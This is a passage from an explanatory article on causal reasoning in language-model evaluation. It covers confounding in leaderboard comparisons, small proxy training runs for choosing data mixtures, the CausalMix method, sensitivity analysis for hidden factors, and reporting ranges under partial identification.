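
They consider this evidence for the link, but it looks weak. Mathematics scores rose by 3 to 5 points in the Qwen models, which could be due to chance variation in fine-tuning, and did not rise in the other two. Training on IFEval itself may also have improved the models' performance on that test more than their ability to follow instructions in general.

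The analysis also needs strong assumptions: benchmark scores are linear combinations of the three abilities, the causal order is the same for every base model, and the sources of variation are roughly independent. The last assumption fails if teams that add instruction data also tend to add mathematics data, because sharing a base model doesn't control for what each team did afterwards. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because their statistical model fitted better without it, and they say their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four.

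Their more dependable finding is that the pattern of scores differs between base models. They hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them better using only other descendants of that base than using the whole leaderboard. An evaluator who wants to know what a fine-tuning method would do to one model should give most weight to results from the same base.

### Do small training runs pick the right data?

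A developer can avoid much of this confounding with proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict how a change would affect a large one. For instance, it could train a small model on each of 25 candidate datasets, then train the large model on the best one.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion for about 80 percent of the 300 pairs of datasets. A run at the smaller size takes roughly 2 percent of the compute of a run at the larger one.

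Some errors involved near ties. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets. Other errors came from real crossovers, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size can't predict a crossover. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes can in principle, but none of the eight curve-fitting methods in the study beat the single-size ranking for the same amount of compute.

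How well small models predicted results also depended heavily on the test. They could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, with very little compute, but they were almost useless for BoolQ. On two programming tests, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to distinguish the datasets. Measuring how much probability they gave to the correct answer instead raised prediction accuracy from about chance to 80 percent. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

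*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* reports better predictions from much smaller models. It reanalyses 512 training runs of 1-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture of 17 data sources. Formulas fitted to these runs correctly ranked 86 to 94 percent of pairs of mixtures at 1 billion parameters. The most accurate formula included interactions between pairs of sources. For example, scientific papers and code looked unhelpful by themselves but reduced the loss when combined with general web text.

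These figures are probably higher because the task was easier. The runs predicted loss, which is less noisy than benchmark accuracy, and randomly chosen mixtures can differ more from each other than carefully prepared datasets do. There were also only 64 mixtures at the largest size.

### When small runs mislead

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size, which can favour some datasets over others. Wang and colleagues instead tuned the large models separately for each of 23 datasets. When the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates, their rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the tuned large models' rankings. Training the small models at between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual learning rate raised the correlation above 0.92.

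Wang and colleagues argue that a very small training step mainly shows whether a dataset moves the model in a useful direction. With larger steps, the result also depends on the curvature of the loss, and therefore on the exact settings. The small models end up badly trained, but the developer only needs to rank them. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified kind of model. Their experiments stop at 1 billion parameters and cover only training that uses each document once.

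Predictions can also fail across training stages, even if the model's size stays the same. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned each one. Perplexity, the usual pretraining measure, shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The version with lower perplexity was the better model after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance.

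One likely reason is that some versions were trained to fill gaps in text instead of predicting what comes next. This training can help with later fine-tuning but make ordinary perplexity worse. A measure based on filling gaps was right in 61 to 70 percent of pairs, and a classifier that combined five measures was right in about 75 percent. The classifier was less reliable when two models had similar results after fine-tuning, which is when a developer most needs help choosing.

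None of these studies predicted results for models above 1 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and the evidence doesn't show how quickly prediction accuracy falls as the size gap grows.

### CausalMix

In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine small runs with an explicit causal analysis and test the result on a larger model. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples in a randomly chosen mixture of five domains: coding, instruction following, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety. Because the mixture was random, other causes of the score don't systematically vary with it, so the mixture's effect on the small model can be identified.

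The best mixture may depend on the available examples. For each run, Tang and colleagues therefore also recorded three properties of the pool from which they drew the examples, roughly its difficulty, complexity and writing quality. They approximate the score as

Y ≈ g(X) + θ₁(X) log T₁ + … + θ₅(X) log T₅

where X describes the pool, g(X) is the baseline score for such a pool, and T₁ to T₅ are the shares of the five domains. Each θ shows how much the score responds to a domain's share, although no share can change alone.

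Tang and colleagues used the fitted formula to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model trained on this mixture averaged 62.3 on the development tests they had used to measure Y, compared with 60.0 for equal shares of the five domains. It scored 10.8 points higher on coding and 7.5 higher on safety, but 0.4 to 1.7 points lower in the other four areas.

On tests that had played no part in choosing the mixture, the advantage disappeared as the amount of data grew:

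| Parameters | Examples | Equal shares, unseen tests | CausalMix, unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 100,000 | 24.4 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 billion | 400,000 | 24.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 billion | 800,000 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion | 800,000 | 49.6 | 48.0 |

In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the mixture with equal shares did better on the unseen tests than all seven other mixtures, though the differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The results still support the claim that CausalMix found a mixture that raised the scores it was designed to raise, but not the broader claim that it finds better data.

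The method did better in a second transfer test. Tang and colleagues reused the 512 runs to choose a mixture of code and mathematics for a different model with 4 billion parameters. That model averaged 66.7 on four tests, compared with 63.8 for equal shares. In both cases, random assignment justifies the causal conclusion about the small model. Applying that conclusion to a larger model also requires assuming that good mixtures stay good as models and datasets grow.

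### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who compares existing models can never be sure of having measured every relevant difference between them. A useful check is to calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose newer models lead older ones by 8 points after an adjustment for compute, and the analyst concludes that newer methods are responsible. Write the score as

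score = a + b × N + γ × U + ε

where N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, U is 1 if the model has the hidden factor and 0 otherwise, and ε is random error. The factor is worth γ points. If a share p₁ of newer models and a share p₀ of older ones have it, the average lead is

observed lead = b + γ × (p₁ − p₀)

The second term is the bias. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) uses the same product of a factor's effect and its difference in prevalence. If the factor adds 10 points and is present in 90 percent of newer models but 10 percent of older ones, the bias is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points. This equals the entire lead, so b is zero.

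A weaker factor could still make the lead statistically uncertain. *Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023) counts an effect as explained away once the bias is large enough for the effect's confidence interval to include zero, and recommends listing the combinations that would do this. If the 8-point lead has a confidence interval from 5 to 11, a 5-point bias is enough.

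| Value of the hidden factor | Difference in prevalence that explains all 8 points | Difference that makes the interval include zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| 8 points | 100 percentage points | 63 percentage points |
| 10 points | 80 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| 20 points | 40 percentage points | 25 percentage points |

The table doesn't show whether such a factor exists, so the analyst needs evidence about which rows are realistic. Training on the test task is a good candidate for the factor. It raised MMLU scores by 8.6 points in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, so it could explain the newer models' whole 7.3-point lead if it were 85 percentage points more common among them than among the older ones. A difference that large is plausible.

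The formula assumes that the factor has the same effect in both groups. The effects of several hidden factors can also add up or cancel out, so ruling out one factor doesn't establish the conclusion.

How much another factor biases a comparison depends on how common that factor is in each group of models actually compared. Suppose half of the models at every compute level were trained on carefully cleaned data. Developers publish every high-compute model but publish low-compute models only if their data is clean. Clean data is then 50 percentage points more common among the published low-compute models than among the published high-compute ones. If clean data raises scores by 10 points, a comparison of published models will underestimate the benefit of compute by 5 points, even though compute and clean data are unrelated across all models.

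### Reporting a range

Sometimes the evidence can rule out many values of a quantity without determining its exact value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if more than one value is compatible with the data. The analyst then reports the range of possible values.

Suppose 60 percent of existing models used a certain data filter and averaged 70 on a test, while the other 40 percent averaged 60. Nobody knows what the first group would have scored without the filter or the second group with it. If those missing averages could be anything from 0 to 100, then

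average with the filter = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (0 to 100) = 42 to 82

average without the filter = 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (0 to 100) = 24 to 84

The filter's average effect is therefore somewhere between 42 − 84 = −42 and 82 − 24 = 58 points. This is too wide to be useful, but it shows how little the 10-point gap proves without further assumptions. Adding assumptions narrows the range:

| Assumption | Possible average effect |
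|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 100 | −42 to 58 |
| The filter also never lowers a score | 0 to 58 |
| The missing averages lie between 50 and 80 | −10 to 20 |
| The missing averages lie between 50 and 80, and the filter never lowers a score | 0 to 20 |

A reader who doubts that the filter is always harmless can use the third row instead of the fourth. These ranges exclude sampling error, which would widen them.

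Ranges also help when an analyst knows only half of the bias formula. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) derives limits for this case and recommends them as a rough check. On a test scored from 0 to 100, no factor can raise a score by more than 100 points. If a helpful hidden factor is at most 5 percentage points more common in newer models, it can explain at most 5 points of their 8-point lead, however large its effect, so at least 3 points must have another cause.

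Even a wide range of possible scores can be enough to tell whether a model would cross a threshold. If a model would have scored between 48 and 60 without a particular dataset, it would have stayed below a threshold of 65. With a range of 58 to 68, the evaluator would need better evidence or a defensible extra assumption to decide.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that reporting only a range can hide findings that the data support. Two studies might both report an effect between −10 and 20 points, even though one includes a controlled experiment in which small models clearly gained 4 points. Readers who see the experimental result next to the range can tell which models the evidence covers directly and how uncertain the effect is for the rest.
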